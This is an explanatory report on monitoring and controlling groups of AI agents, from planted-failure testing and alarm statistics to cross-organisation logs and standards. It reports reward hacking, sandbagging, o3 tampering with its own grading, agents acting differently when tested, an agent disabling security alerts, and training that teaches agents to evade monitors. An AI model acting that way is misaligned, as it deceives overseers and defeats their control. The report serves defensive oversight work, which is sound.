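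The result is purely theoretical and covers two agents that decide at the same moment without communicating. The researchers did not test it on language models. Still, it shows why testing each agent with the others switched off can't establish that the group will stop. A company should test the agents together, and use the gateway and the access system for any stop that must not fail.

### When to hand over to a human

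The observer should hand over any decision that depends on what people want. The date-format loop needs such a decision. More evidence about the agents won't settle which task matters more or whether the company should pay for a version that supports both formats, so an observer that chose would be setting company policy.

The observer should also leave the decision to a person when the possible harm is irreversible and the evidence is unclear, or when the proposed intervention would harm people outside the group. For example, pausing all twenty agents during a release to customers may do more damage than the suspected fault. The observer should ask for help if the same alarm returns after one or two interventions, because its diagnosis is then probably wrong.

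Formal work supports asking a human when uncertain, within limits. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, analyse an agent that doesn't know which of two games it is playing. The agent typically becomes more likely to ask a human as its uncertainty grows, but it never has a reason to ask one who would always choose the worse option. For an observer, this means a handover is useful only if the person has the knowledge and time to judge better than the observer can.

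Time is likely to be the tighter limit. If a person had to check all 55 of the autoencoder's daily alarms at ten minutes each, the work would take more than nine hours a day. The observer should handle reversible, low-stakes cases itself and let a person review a sample later.

The observer should hold the disputed action before asking a person, so that waiting for an answer doesn't reduce how much of the loss can still be prevented. The request should be short enough to answer in a minute or two. For the date-format loop, the observer could report that two agents have reversed each other's edits three times, quote the two conflicting instructions and link to the edits. It should also list the choices, such as keeping the old format, adopting the new one or supporting both, and name the agents waiting for the answer.

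The operator also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody replies. An irreversible action, such as deleting customer data, should stay on hold and the request should go to another person. If the action is reversible, the observer can leave the last working version in place, give the two agents other tasks and ask again in the morning.

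## Testing an observer and keeping it independent

The rule for choosing an intervention depends on p, the chance that an alarm is real, and an operator can estimate p only by testing the observer. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. The invented company should test the observer on its own agents, because an observer that works on one company's traffic may fail on another's.

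### Planting failures in a copy of the system

The company first records several weeks of ordinary work, including busy days and releases. It then copies the repository to a closed environment and has twenty agents work there on realistic tasks. In some runs the testers plant a failure. To cause the date-format loop, they give two agents incompatible instructions about the same function. In a matching run, the two instructions are compatible, so an observer can't pass by flagging every function that two agents share.

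The testers should plant the cause and let the agents produce the failure, because real agents may word things in ways the testers wouldn't think of. Sometimes the agents will notice the conflict and avoid the loop, so the testers need their own way to establish what happened. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* recommends tasks where they can be certain of this. For the loop, a short script can count how often the function returned to an earlier version.

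Agents' own reports are a poor basis for judging what they did. When Google tested a plug-in for coding agents, a language-model judge that read only the agents' final answers failed 3 of 11 runs that had met the criteria, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*. For example, an agent could check a command as required but not mention it in its answer.

If the testers can plant all twelve failures listed in the earlier table of checks, they should use eight to set the observer's thresholds and keep four for the final test. If the observer then catches 90% of new runs with the eight familiar failures and 40% of runs with the other four, 40% is the better estimate of how often it will catch failures that nobody foresaw. The testers should also hold out some group structures, for example by setting thresholds on groups with a central orchestrator and testing on agents arranged in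 a chain.

Test results can also depend on how testers produce the failures. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one monitor on synthetic attacks from several sources. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. The company should have at least two people design planted failures separately, and report the worst result as well as the average. Real failures could still be harder to catch, since AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks are representative.

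Agents may behave differently, and sometimes worse, when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what an evaluator wants, heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that monitors became substantially less reliable when agents knew about them. The company should therefore test the observer both with agents that know about it and with agents that don't.

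### Measuring delay and harm averted

Testers also need to measure the time to detection, because an alarm that arrives after the harm has little value. The clock should start at the first event in the failure and stop when the alarm reaches someone who can act. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

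Missed failures have no detection time, so leaving them out of the average makes a poor observer look fast. If an observer catches five of ten loops after two minutes each and the other five run undetected until evening, its average delay is still two minutes. The share of all failures caught within ten minutes is more informative, and in this example it is 50%.

To measure harm averted, the testers run the same jobs with interventions on and off. Suppose a planted loop costs $500 without interventions and $120 with them, while false alarms cost an average of $3 on each normal run. If 2% of real runs fail, interventions save an average of $7.60 per run and cost $2.94. If only 0.5% fail, they save $1.90 and cost $2.99, so the company would do better to switch them off. Interventions pay for themselves only when more than about 0.8% of runs fail.

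All these results can become out of date when a company deploys a new model. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI point out that behavior changes immediately, while the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model until someone updates them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which reports their analysis, also notes that companies tend to trim monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. A rule for a rare disaster may never fire in real use, so the company should instead judge it by whether it catches planted failures.

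The company should repeat the test before it moves its agents to a new model and after any change to their tools or the software around them. A fixed set of old failures shows whether the observer has become worse, but the designers will gradually fit the observer to that set, so each round also needs some new failures.

### What the base rate does to the alarms

Suppose that 10 of the company's 10,000 daily messages are harmful. The best single model in the Sentinel evaluation had a recall of 0.84 and a false positive rate of 0.11. At those rates, the observer would catch about 8 of the harmful messages and flag about 1,100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision would be under 1%. At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 185 hours to review one day's alarms.

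With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 - b))

In the Sentinel evaluation, half of the messages were attacks, so b was 0.5 and precision was 88%. At the company, one message in 1,000 is an attack, so b is 0.001 and the same observer has a precision of 0.8%. Its false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 130, to about 0.08%, for half of its alarms to be real.

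A small test set can't show that an observer's false positive rate is this low. If an observer flags none of n harmless messages, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 500 messages, that limit is 0.6%, or 60 false alarms a day. The company would need about 3,600 harmless messages without a false alarm to be confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.08%.

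A second reader can remove many false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones, people receive about 63 alarms a day, of which 7 or 8 are real. But if the second reader makes mostly the same mistakes as the first and confirms 40% of the false alarms, people still receive nearly 450 a day.

The observer can also group its alarms by incident. Suppose it sorts all messages into groups of five about the same task and file, and the ten harmful messages form two of these groups. It alerts a person only when it has flagged at least three messages in a group. If its errors are independent from one message to the next, it has a 97% chance of alerting someone to a harmful group and a 1.1% chance of alerting someone to a harmless one.

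It is optimistic to assume that an observer's errors are independent across messages, because an observer that wrongly flags one message about a security report will probably flag the replies as well. In the extreme case, it flags either all five messages in a group or none. Precision is then no better than before, although people have only a fifth as many alarms to read.

| Arrangement | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
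|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged message | 8.4 | 1,099 | 0.8% |
| Second reader with different errors | 7.6 | 55 | 12% |
| Second reader with mostly the same errors | 7.6 | 440 | 1.7% |
| Three of five in a group, independent errors | 1.9 (of 2 incidents) | 22 | 8% |
| Three of five in a group, identical errors within each group | 1.7 (of 2 incidents) | 220 | 0.8% |

People are most useful for reviewing cases that have already been flagged. Kale and colleagues found that sending human reviewers only these cases raised recall by about 15% at a false positive rate of 1%.

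Measuring what the observer misses in real use takes longer. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automatic screen to a model for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The company's observer would miss one or two harmful messages a day, so a 5% sample would include one of them about every twelve days, and the reviewer might not recognise it. Planting failures is a quicker way to estimate recall, but the sample may reveal failures nobody thought to plant.

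### How well AI models audit transcripts

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured this trade-off between misses and false alarms with recent models. They used MALT, METR's collection of transcripts in which frontier models work on software and research tasks. In October 2025, METR's human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misconduct. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with two auditors METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

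They looked mainly for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score on a task, and sandbagging, which means hiding one's true abilities. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor flagged one easy case, in which OpenAI's o3 tampered with the grading of its own work and explained this in its written reasoning.

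Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the audit. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have changed this, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. An operator should count refusals in any test, because an observer that refuses to read a transcript misses whatever it contains.

Each day, an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch one or two of the invented company's two failed jobs and raise about ten false alarms. This looks much better than the 1,100 false alarms on messages, partly because failures make up 1% of jobs but only 0.1% of messages. Reading whole jobs therefore makes high precision easier to achieve, although the alarm may come after the damage is done.

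Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not suitable where an operator must catch nearly every case. An operator who knows an auditor's error rates can correct for them:

share of bad runs = (share flagged - f) / (r - f)

If the auditor flags 6.5% of runs, with r at 0.80 and f at 0.05, about 2% of runs are bad. The operator can estimate this without knowing which runs are bad, but needs an accurate f. If the true false positive rate were 6%, the same flag rate would imply that only 0.7% of runs were bad. When failures are rare, a small error in f can be larger than the failure rate itself.

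The study gives good evidence that current models can recognise misconduct in a single agent's transcript, but little evidence about collective failures. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, warn more generally that results at one level of an evaluation may not carry over to another. The sandbagging cases also came mostly from models told to do badly, and an agent that underperforms for its own reasons might leave different signs.

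### What a developer should be able to show

A good detection rate isn't enough if the observer never sees the failure or can't be relied on to report it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims about monitoring that outside evaluators should test inside an AI company. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which makes the Watcher monitor, so he has both experience of monitoring and a commercial interest in it.

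The first claim is coverage, meaning that monitors run everywhere the company uses its agents internally. Coverage limits how many failures an observer can catch. An observer that reads 90% of the work and catches 80% of the failures in it will catch 72% of all failures if they are spread evenly, and fewer if they are more common in the unread part. Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but that figure doesn't cover its other uses of agents.

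The second claim, about capability, is that the monitors would detect agents that began to operate inside the company without authorisation. In a post, Redwood Research describes two ways to support such a claim. Testers can check whether the actual model can fool the test, or plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the test catches it. Redwood argues that neither method yet gives strong support. Catching planted failures shows only that the observer catches failures like those.

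The third claim is that the monitors are trusted. In AI safety, a trusted model is usually one that its developers have good reason to believe won't work against them. Trust is separate from skill, because an observer could recognise every failure and still not report some of them.

monika_j and Hobbhahn also want evaluators to check whether a company would disclose an incident appropriately. They leave out containment, such as closed environments and blocks on actions. A company could therefore meet all of their claims and still be unable to stop an agent.

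Outsiders have begun to check some of this. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitors' prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They mainly examined how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable the monitoring. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

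In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for longer assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask to cut confidential information, but not to cut a finding just because it is unfavourable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

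Von Arx's objection is strong, because employees often know of undocumented gaps. Still, two outsiders with access to the code found weaknesses within three weeks, which is a good argument for even limited access. The invented company could apply this idea cheaply by having someone outside the observer's team plant the failures and report the results directly to management.

### When observer and workers share blind spots

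Companies often build their monitors from their own models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note. If the observer and the workers are the same model, the observer may accept a worker's mistake for the same reason the worker did. Similarly, METR's investigators noticed after the July incident that their AI reader often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

A second observer adds less the more its errors overlap with the first's. Suppose two observers each miss 20% of failures, and the company investigates when either raises an alarm. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of failures. If the second observer misses half of what the first misses, both will miss 10%. Two identical copies would still miss 20%, so the second would add only expense. Two observers with unrelated errors also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless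 runs, together they will flag almost 10%.

Using models from different families should reduce the overlap, but models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text. Hall and Thompson leave open whether models judge others from the same developer too leniently. The invented company can measure the overlap by counting how many planted failures both observers miss.

The table estimates the cost of variety by applying Apollo Research's monitor prices to the 500 readings a day that the company's listener makes. The true cost would depend on the length of each reading.

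| Observer | Cost per reading | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.044 | $22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 alone | $0.19 | $95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.34 | $170 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | $0.42 | $210 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.89 | $445 |

A company can afford a variety of models because a mixed group of smaller ones costs less than one large model. It could also run the two-model group on everything and send one reading in ten to the most expensive group, for about $67 a day. The observer doesn't need to be as capable as the workers. Kale and colleagues found that weaker models could reliably monitor stronger agents when the software around the monitor organised the transcript well.

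An observer that uses a different model from the worker can still lose its independence if it relies on the worker's own account. Help Net Security reports that human reviewers tend to accept the explanation an agent attaches to its code. The observer could first judge the changes without the explanation, then read it and record whether its verdict changed. Over several months, agents' blind spots can also build up in the tests and documentation they write, which reviewers then use to decide what is normal. People should therefore write the tests for the most important functions, or at least check them.

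### Records the workers can't change

An observer needs evidence that the workers can't alter. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can break a rule and also spend effort on hiding the violation. More frequent audits deter some violations, but they give agents that still break the rule more reason to hide it. If auditors find fewer violations, it could therefore be because agents are behaving better or because they are hiding more.

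In Gans and Holden's model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives attempts to hide it, agents don't know in advance whether an audit is coming, and penalties are large enough. If agents can easily erase all the evidence, larger penalties can't guarantee detection. The model also supports giving agents credit for stopping when a task can't be completed safely, because an agent that earns credit only for finishing may have nothing to lose by breaking a rule. Gans and Holden didn't test the model on real agents, which may not weigh penalties against rewards as neatly as it assumes.

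Agents can also damage the observer by accident. In a case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. At the invented company, the observer's code, prompts and thresholds should therefore be stored outside the repository where the twenty agents work. The agents' accounts shouldn't be able to change the observer's logs or how alarms reach people. Their read access should also be limited, because agents that can read the thresholds may adjust their behaviour to them.

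### Training workers against the observer

Using the observer's alarms to train workers can teach them kinds of misconduct that the observer doesn't flag. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for behaviour they want and penalise it for behaviour they don't. If each alarm brings a penalty, the model can avoid penalties either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the observer misses.

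Suppose workers take a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 1,000 training runs, and the observer flags 80 of them. Training against these alarms removes 90% of the shortcuts that the observer flags but only 10% of those it misses, leaving 8 flagged and 18 missed. Misconduct has fallen by 74%, but alarms have fallen by 90%, and the observer's recall has dropped from 80% to 31%. Anyone who still assumed a recall of 80% would estimate that 10 shortcuts remained instead of 26.

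*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce this advantage in the training runs the paper examined. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself is riskier, because a model could learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

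*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) allows that supervising each step of the reasoning might improve safety enough to be worthwhile, even if the reasoning then became less useful to a monitor. Whether to do this depends on how much the training improves behaviour and how much other evidence the developers have.

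A developer that trains workers on an observer's verdicts should keep a second observer, preferably from another model family, out of the training. If the first observer raises fewer alarms while the second raises as many as before, the workers have probably learned to satisfy the first without behaving better. The second observer gradually becomes less useful if developers keep choosing the versions of the workers that it flags least.

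Companies that never train a model can create the same pressure. If engineers at the invented company rewrite the agents' instructions every week and keep whichever version causes the fewest alarms, they are selecting for agents that the observer doesn't flag. They should instead choose versions based on the results of the work and the planted failures, and use the alarm count only to decide what to investigate.

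## Watching agents that belong to different organisations

The invented company's observer can hold any of its agents' requests because the company owns the agents, the gateway and the logs. It cannot hold requests from another organisation's agents. Suppose that agent B belongs to a customer. Agent A sends the customer an invoice with the new date format. B's instructions require the old format, so B rejects the invoice and asks for a corrected copy, but A sends the same invoice again. Each company's observer can read the messages between the two agents but only its own agent's instructions, so each may conclude that the other company's agent is faulty.

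Research on agents that belong to different organisations is recent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covered only agents under one organisation's control, leaving other settings to future work. The follow-up, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), also covers agents whose organisations accept common rules, such as a marketplace's terms, and agents that meet on the open internet, where no common authority exists.

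### Fragments of one record

In one of the follow-up's examples, a company's agent spends several days negotiating to buy server hardware. Partway through, the company corrects the agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller's observer can't detect the mistake because the limit is in the buyer's access system. After the deal, the buyer can't cancel alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the terms before they commit, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period.

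Companies also have good reasons to keep their records private, because a full log of agent A's work would contain customers' names, prices and code. Even without the log, another company can infer private facts from the pattern of an agent's refusals and concessions.

Records can be just as fragmented inside one firm. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a hypothetical system of 45 agents whose split monitoring data hides a circular escalation, in which agents pass a case on until it returns to where it started. The expected division of work between three categories is 85%, 13% and 2%, but the actual one is 67%, 15% and 18%.

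Suppose a support agent sends a disputed bill to a billing agent, which sends it to a legal agent, which sends it back to support. Each team's log shows the case arriving and leaving normally. Only someone who follows the case number through all three logs will find the loop. People who approve agents' work can have the same difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a job that uses eleven tools, where one agent's screen shows three of them and another's shows four.

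These examples illustrate a mechanism but don't show how often it occurs. A manager inside one firm can order its teams to combine their logs, but two firms have no shared manager who can do this. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance, each held part of the evidence about the July 2026 attack.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of automated trading programs with different owners doing harm together. Share prices plunged and then largely recovered the same afternoon. The crash temporarily erased about $1 trillion in value, according to Reid and colleagues. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it and published their conclusions in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

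At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it held. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The group's program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, according to a passage of the regulators' report in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program took no account of price or time.

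The volume rule created a feedback loop. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If other programs buy these contracts and quickly resell them to each other, doubling the volume to 200,000, the program then tries to sell 18,000, although no new investor wants to buy. Something like this happened just before the low point. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the report's summary, reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

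An observer needed to measure net purchases, meaning what investors bought minus what they sold, because trading volume alone would have made the market look busy and healthy. By 2:45 p.m., investors who wanted to sell had sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to buy had bought only about 50,000, according to the report's text in Mother Jones (2010). Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that there was "no one culprit".

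At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade, as IFM explains. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The fund group's program kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The market recovered without anyone finding or stopping the original seller. The timing suggests that the pause probably caused the recovery, though one event can't prove it.

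The pause applied only to the E-Mini. FOW reports that a second crisis, in individual shares, began at 2:45. According to Chilton, traders who profit from price differences between markets had spread the disruption to other exchanges within minutes. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far.

### Why regulators wanted one audit trail

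The E-Mini sale ran for 13 minutes before the pause. The regulators' staff took twelve days to publish preliminary findings, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010). The final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Recommendations followed in February 2011, according to the list of documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

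The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that exchanges and brokers kept data that was neither standardised nor fully automated. This caused much of the difficulty, because staff had to obtain the records and make them comparable before they could work out which order led to which.

In 2012, the SEC required the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail. It records each order's entry, any changes, and its execution or cancellation across all the US markets for shares and share options, and links the order to a customer. Brokers began to report to it only in 2020, ten years after the crash. The trail excludes futures, so it would not contain the E-Mini sale that started the crash.

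### Where the comparison fails

Trading regulators had advantages that an observer of AI agents would lack. All E-Mini trades passed through one exchange, which could pause them without asking the traders. AI agents can deal with each other through e-mail, websites and several protocols, so if one service pauses them, they may continue on another.

An order to buy or sell also has a standard form, with a price and a quantity, so a program can add up thousands of orders, which it can't do with messages such as "tidied up the date thing". Organisations may also use the same word differently. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to the sender and the recipient, and each agent then acts on its own interpretation without any error appearing.

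The CFTC and SEC had legal power to demand records and change the rules, but no authority has similar power over agents from many countries and industries. Reid and colleagues point out that companies have no forum for organising a halt across platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection a company that triggered one would have. A pause can also do more damage to agents than to a market. An agent might stop halfway through moving a customer's data, whereas a trader whose order waits five seconds loses little.

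The comparison works best for agents that buy and sell on one platform. Reid and colleagues imagine consumers' agents shopping for insurance. One insurer lowers its price slightly, and thousands of agents switch to it at once. The insurer responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all switch to the next insurer, which then raises its price too. The platform could do what the exchange did in 2010, or require a delay between each agent's decision and the purchase.

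### Proposals for AI agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues examined agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring as ways to find out who uses agents and for what. An identifier ties an agent to the person or organisation responsible for it. Without one, a single owner can register many agents and have them recommend each other, which makes a count of recommendations meaningless. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 agents per owner.

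The technical standards for identifiers already exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Owners also have trouble withdrawing an agent's identifier, because no central service can tell everyone who might rely on it. Identifiers that expire within hours reduce this risk but are awkward for agents that run for months.

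Each organisation can keep its own activity log and sign each entry cryptographically, so that it can't later deny having made the entry. After an incident, investigators join the logs using a shared task identifier. In the invoice dispute, the joined log would show each invoice that A sent, the rule that B applied and B's rejection. As with hashes, a signed entry may still be false, but comparing the logs can reveal a contradiction. If A's log records a message that B's log lacks, at least one log is wrong or incomplete.

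Complete logs may be too expensive to keep. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a bank's agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing every model call and reasoning step would be impractical, and other companies hold some of the data. They recommend a common log format that covers the model, tools and data an agent used, and rules set from the start on who may read the logs and for how long.

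Shared incident reports help when the same problem looks minor to each organisation. Suppose malicious instructions on a public website mislead one agent at each of thirty companies, and each company investigates only after three similar events in a month. None would investigate, although a shared register would show thirty events. The register can contain only what companies notice and choose to report, so Reid and colleagues suggest making reporting compulsory for organisations in a common scheme.

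A trusted intermediary could find some patterns while the agents are still running if each organisation sent it summaries instead of messages. In the invoice dispute, the company might report that a customer had rejected 390 of its last 400 invoices, and the customer might report that it had rejected 390 invoices from one supplier. The intermediary could connect these reports without reading the invoices, then ask both companies to check their instructions.

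Some checks don't require the intermediary to learn even the individual figures. Suppose three companies' agents use a service that can handle 100 requests a second. The companies make 40, 35 and 50 requests, but none wants to disclose its figure. Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own.

| Company | True figure | Shared with first | Shared with second | Shared with third | Figure it sends |
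|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | – | +300 | +120 | 460 |
| Second | 35 | -300 | – | +75 | -190 |
| Third | 50 | -120 | -75 | – | -145 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the three figures add up to the true total of 125. The intermediary learns that the group is overloading the service, but not which company is to blame. Two of the companies could work together to calculate the third's true figure, and any company could report a false one. If one company fails to send its figure, the random numbers no longer cancel and the total is useless. A related method lets an agent prove a single fact, such as that it has enough money for a purchase, without revealing its bank balance.

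None of these proposals is in wide use among AI agents yet, so the last column of the next table lists the most likely source of money for each.

| Proposal | What it could detect | What it reveals | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Impostors, and many agents with one owner | Who is responsible for each agent | Agents' owners, or a government that funds the issuer |
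| Signed activity logs | Which organisation's agent took which step | Tasks, business partners and working patterns | Each organisation, for its own storage |
| Shared incident reports | The same attack or failure at several organisations | Weaknesses and embarrassing mistakes | Members of the scheme, or a public body |
| Intermediary with summaries | Repeated rejections, matching prices and mass switching | Volumes and prices, to the intermediary | Users of the platform, through fees |
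| Privacy-preserving totals | Overuse of a shared resource | Only the total, if the members don't collude | Members, in engineering and computing |

### Standards and law in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done much of the recent work on agent identity. Its first post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), warned against giving agents their users' own passwords, because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent acted. According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a summary by the Japanese technology site @IT, the post also described having a person approve a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance, instead of responding to constant approval requests.

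In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with ten principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access. Its actions should be kept in a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said at a conference that standards are normally much more mature when this kind of work begins (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*).

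These principles would help investigators follow a task from one organisation to another. They would help much less with a group whose agents all have valid identities and permissions but together overload a service.

In October, NIST also issued ten voluntary incident response practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They cover agents that bypass their operators' controls during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The steps include stopping the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This matters to any organisation whose systems another company's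 agents might enter, because practices for the agents' developer don't give the victim access to the developer's logs.

NIST is still planning broader guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise NIST's general advice on incidents and to examine what logging and information sharing AI incidents require. This part of NIST's programme is the most likely to help organisations connect their records.

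Other frameworks have large gaps too. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 of them against 193 threats to multi-agent systems on a three-point scale, expecting an average of at least 2. The average was 1.23 for threats from agents' unpredictability and 1.34 for data leaks. These scores are only a rough guide, because a language model proposed the original list of threats and one certified professional did the initial review. Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers most of any category, yet they give the best one 65.3% coverage overall, so they must be using "coverage" in two senses.

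The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike NIST's guidance. Srikumar and Nguyen note that it requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act also requires these systems to record events automatically and their providers to report serious incidents. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

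The Act addresses interaction between systems only through requirements on each individual system. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. A provider could meet this duty by testing its own agent against simulated partners. The Act doesn't require two organisations to join their logs or appoint anyone to watch their agents together. Authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a dangerous system, but that procedure is far too slow for a failure that unfolds in minutes.

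### Objections to a central observer

An intermediary with access to many companies' records could learn who their customers are, what they charge and when their business is failing. An attacker who broke into its systems would get all of this. Even honest use can do harm, because rival sellers could use published price summaries to keep their prices high. The companies could instead keep their own logs and open them only after an incident. This protects privacy much better, but it can't stop a failure in progress. An intermediary that receives live data is easier to justify where harm spreads within minutes, as it did in 2010, than in slow disputes such as the one over invoices.

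An operator that can suspend agents can use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors, especially if it runs its own agents on the same platform. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the exact triggers for a halt secret so that agents can't stay just below them, but secrecy also prevents the companies from checking that the operator applies the triggers fairly. An independent auditor could review the triggers and every halt without publishing them. If liability is unclear, an operator may instead hesitate to halt anything for fear of lawsuits.

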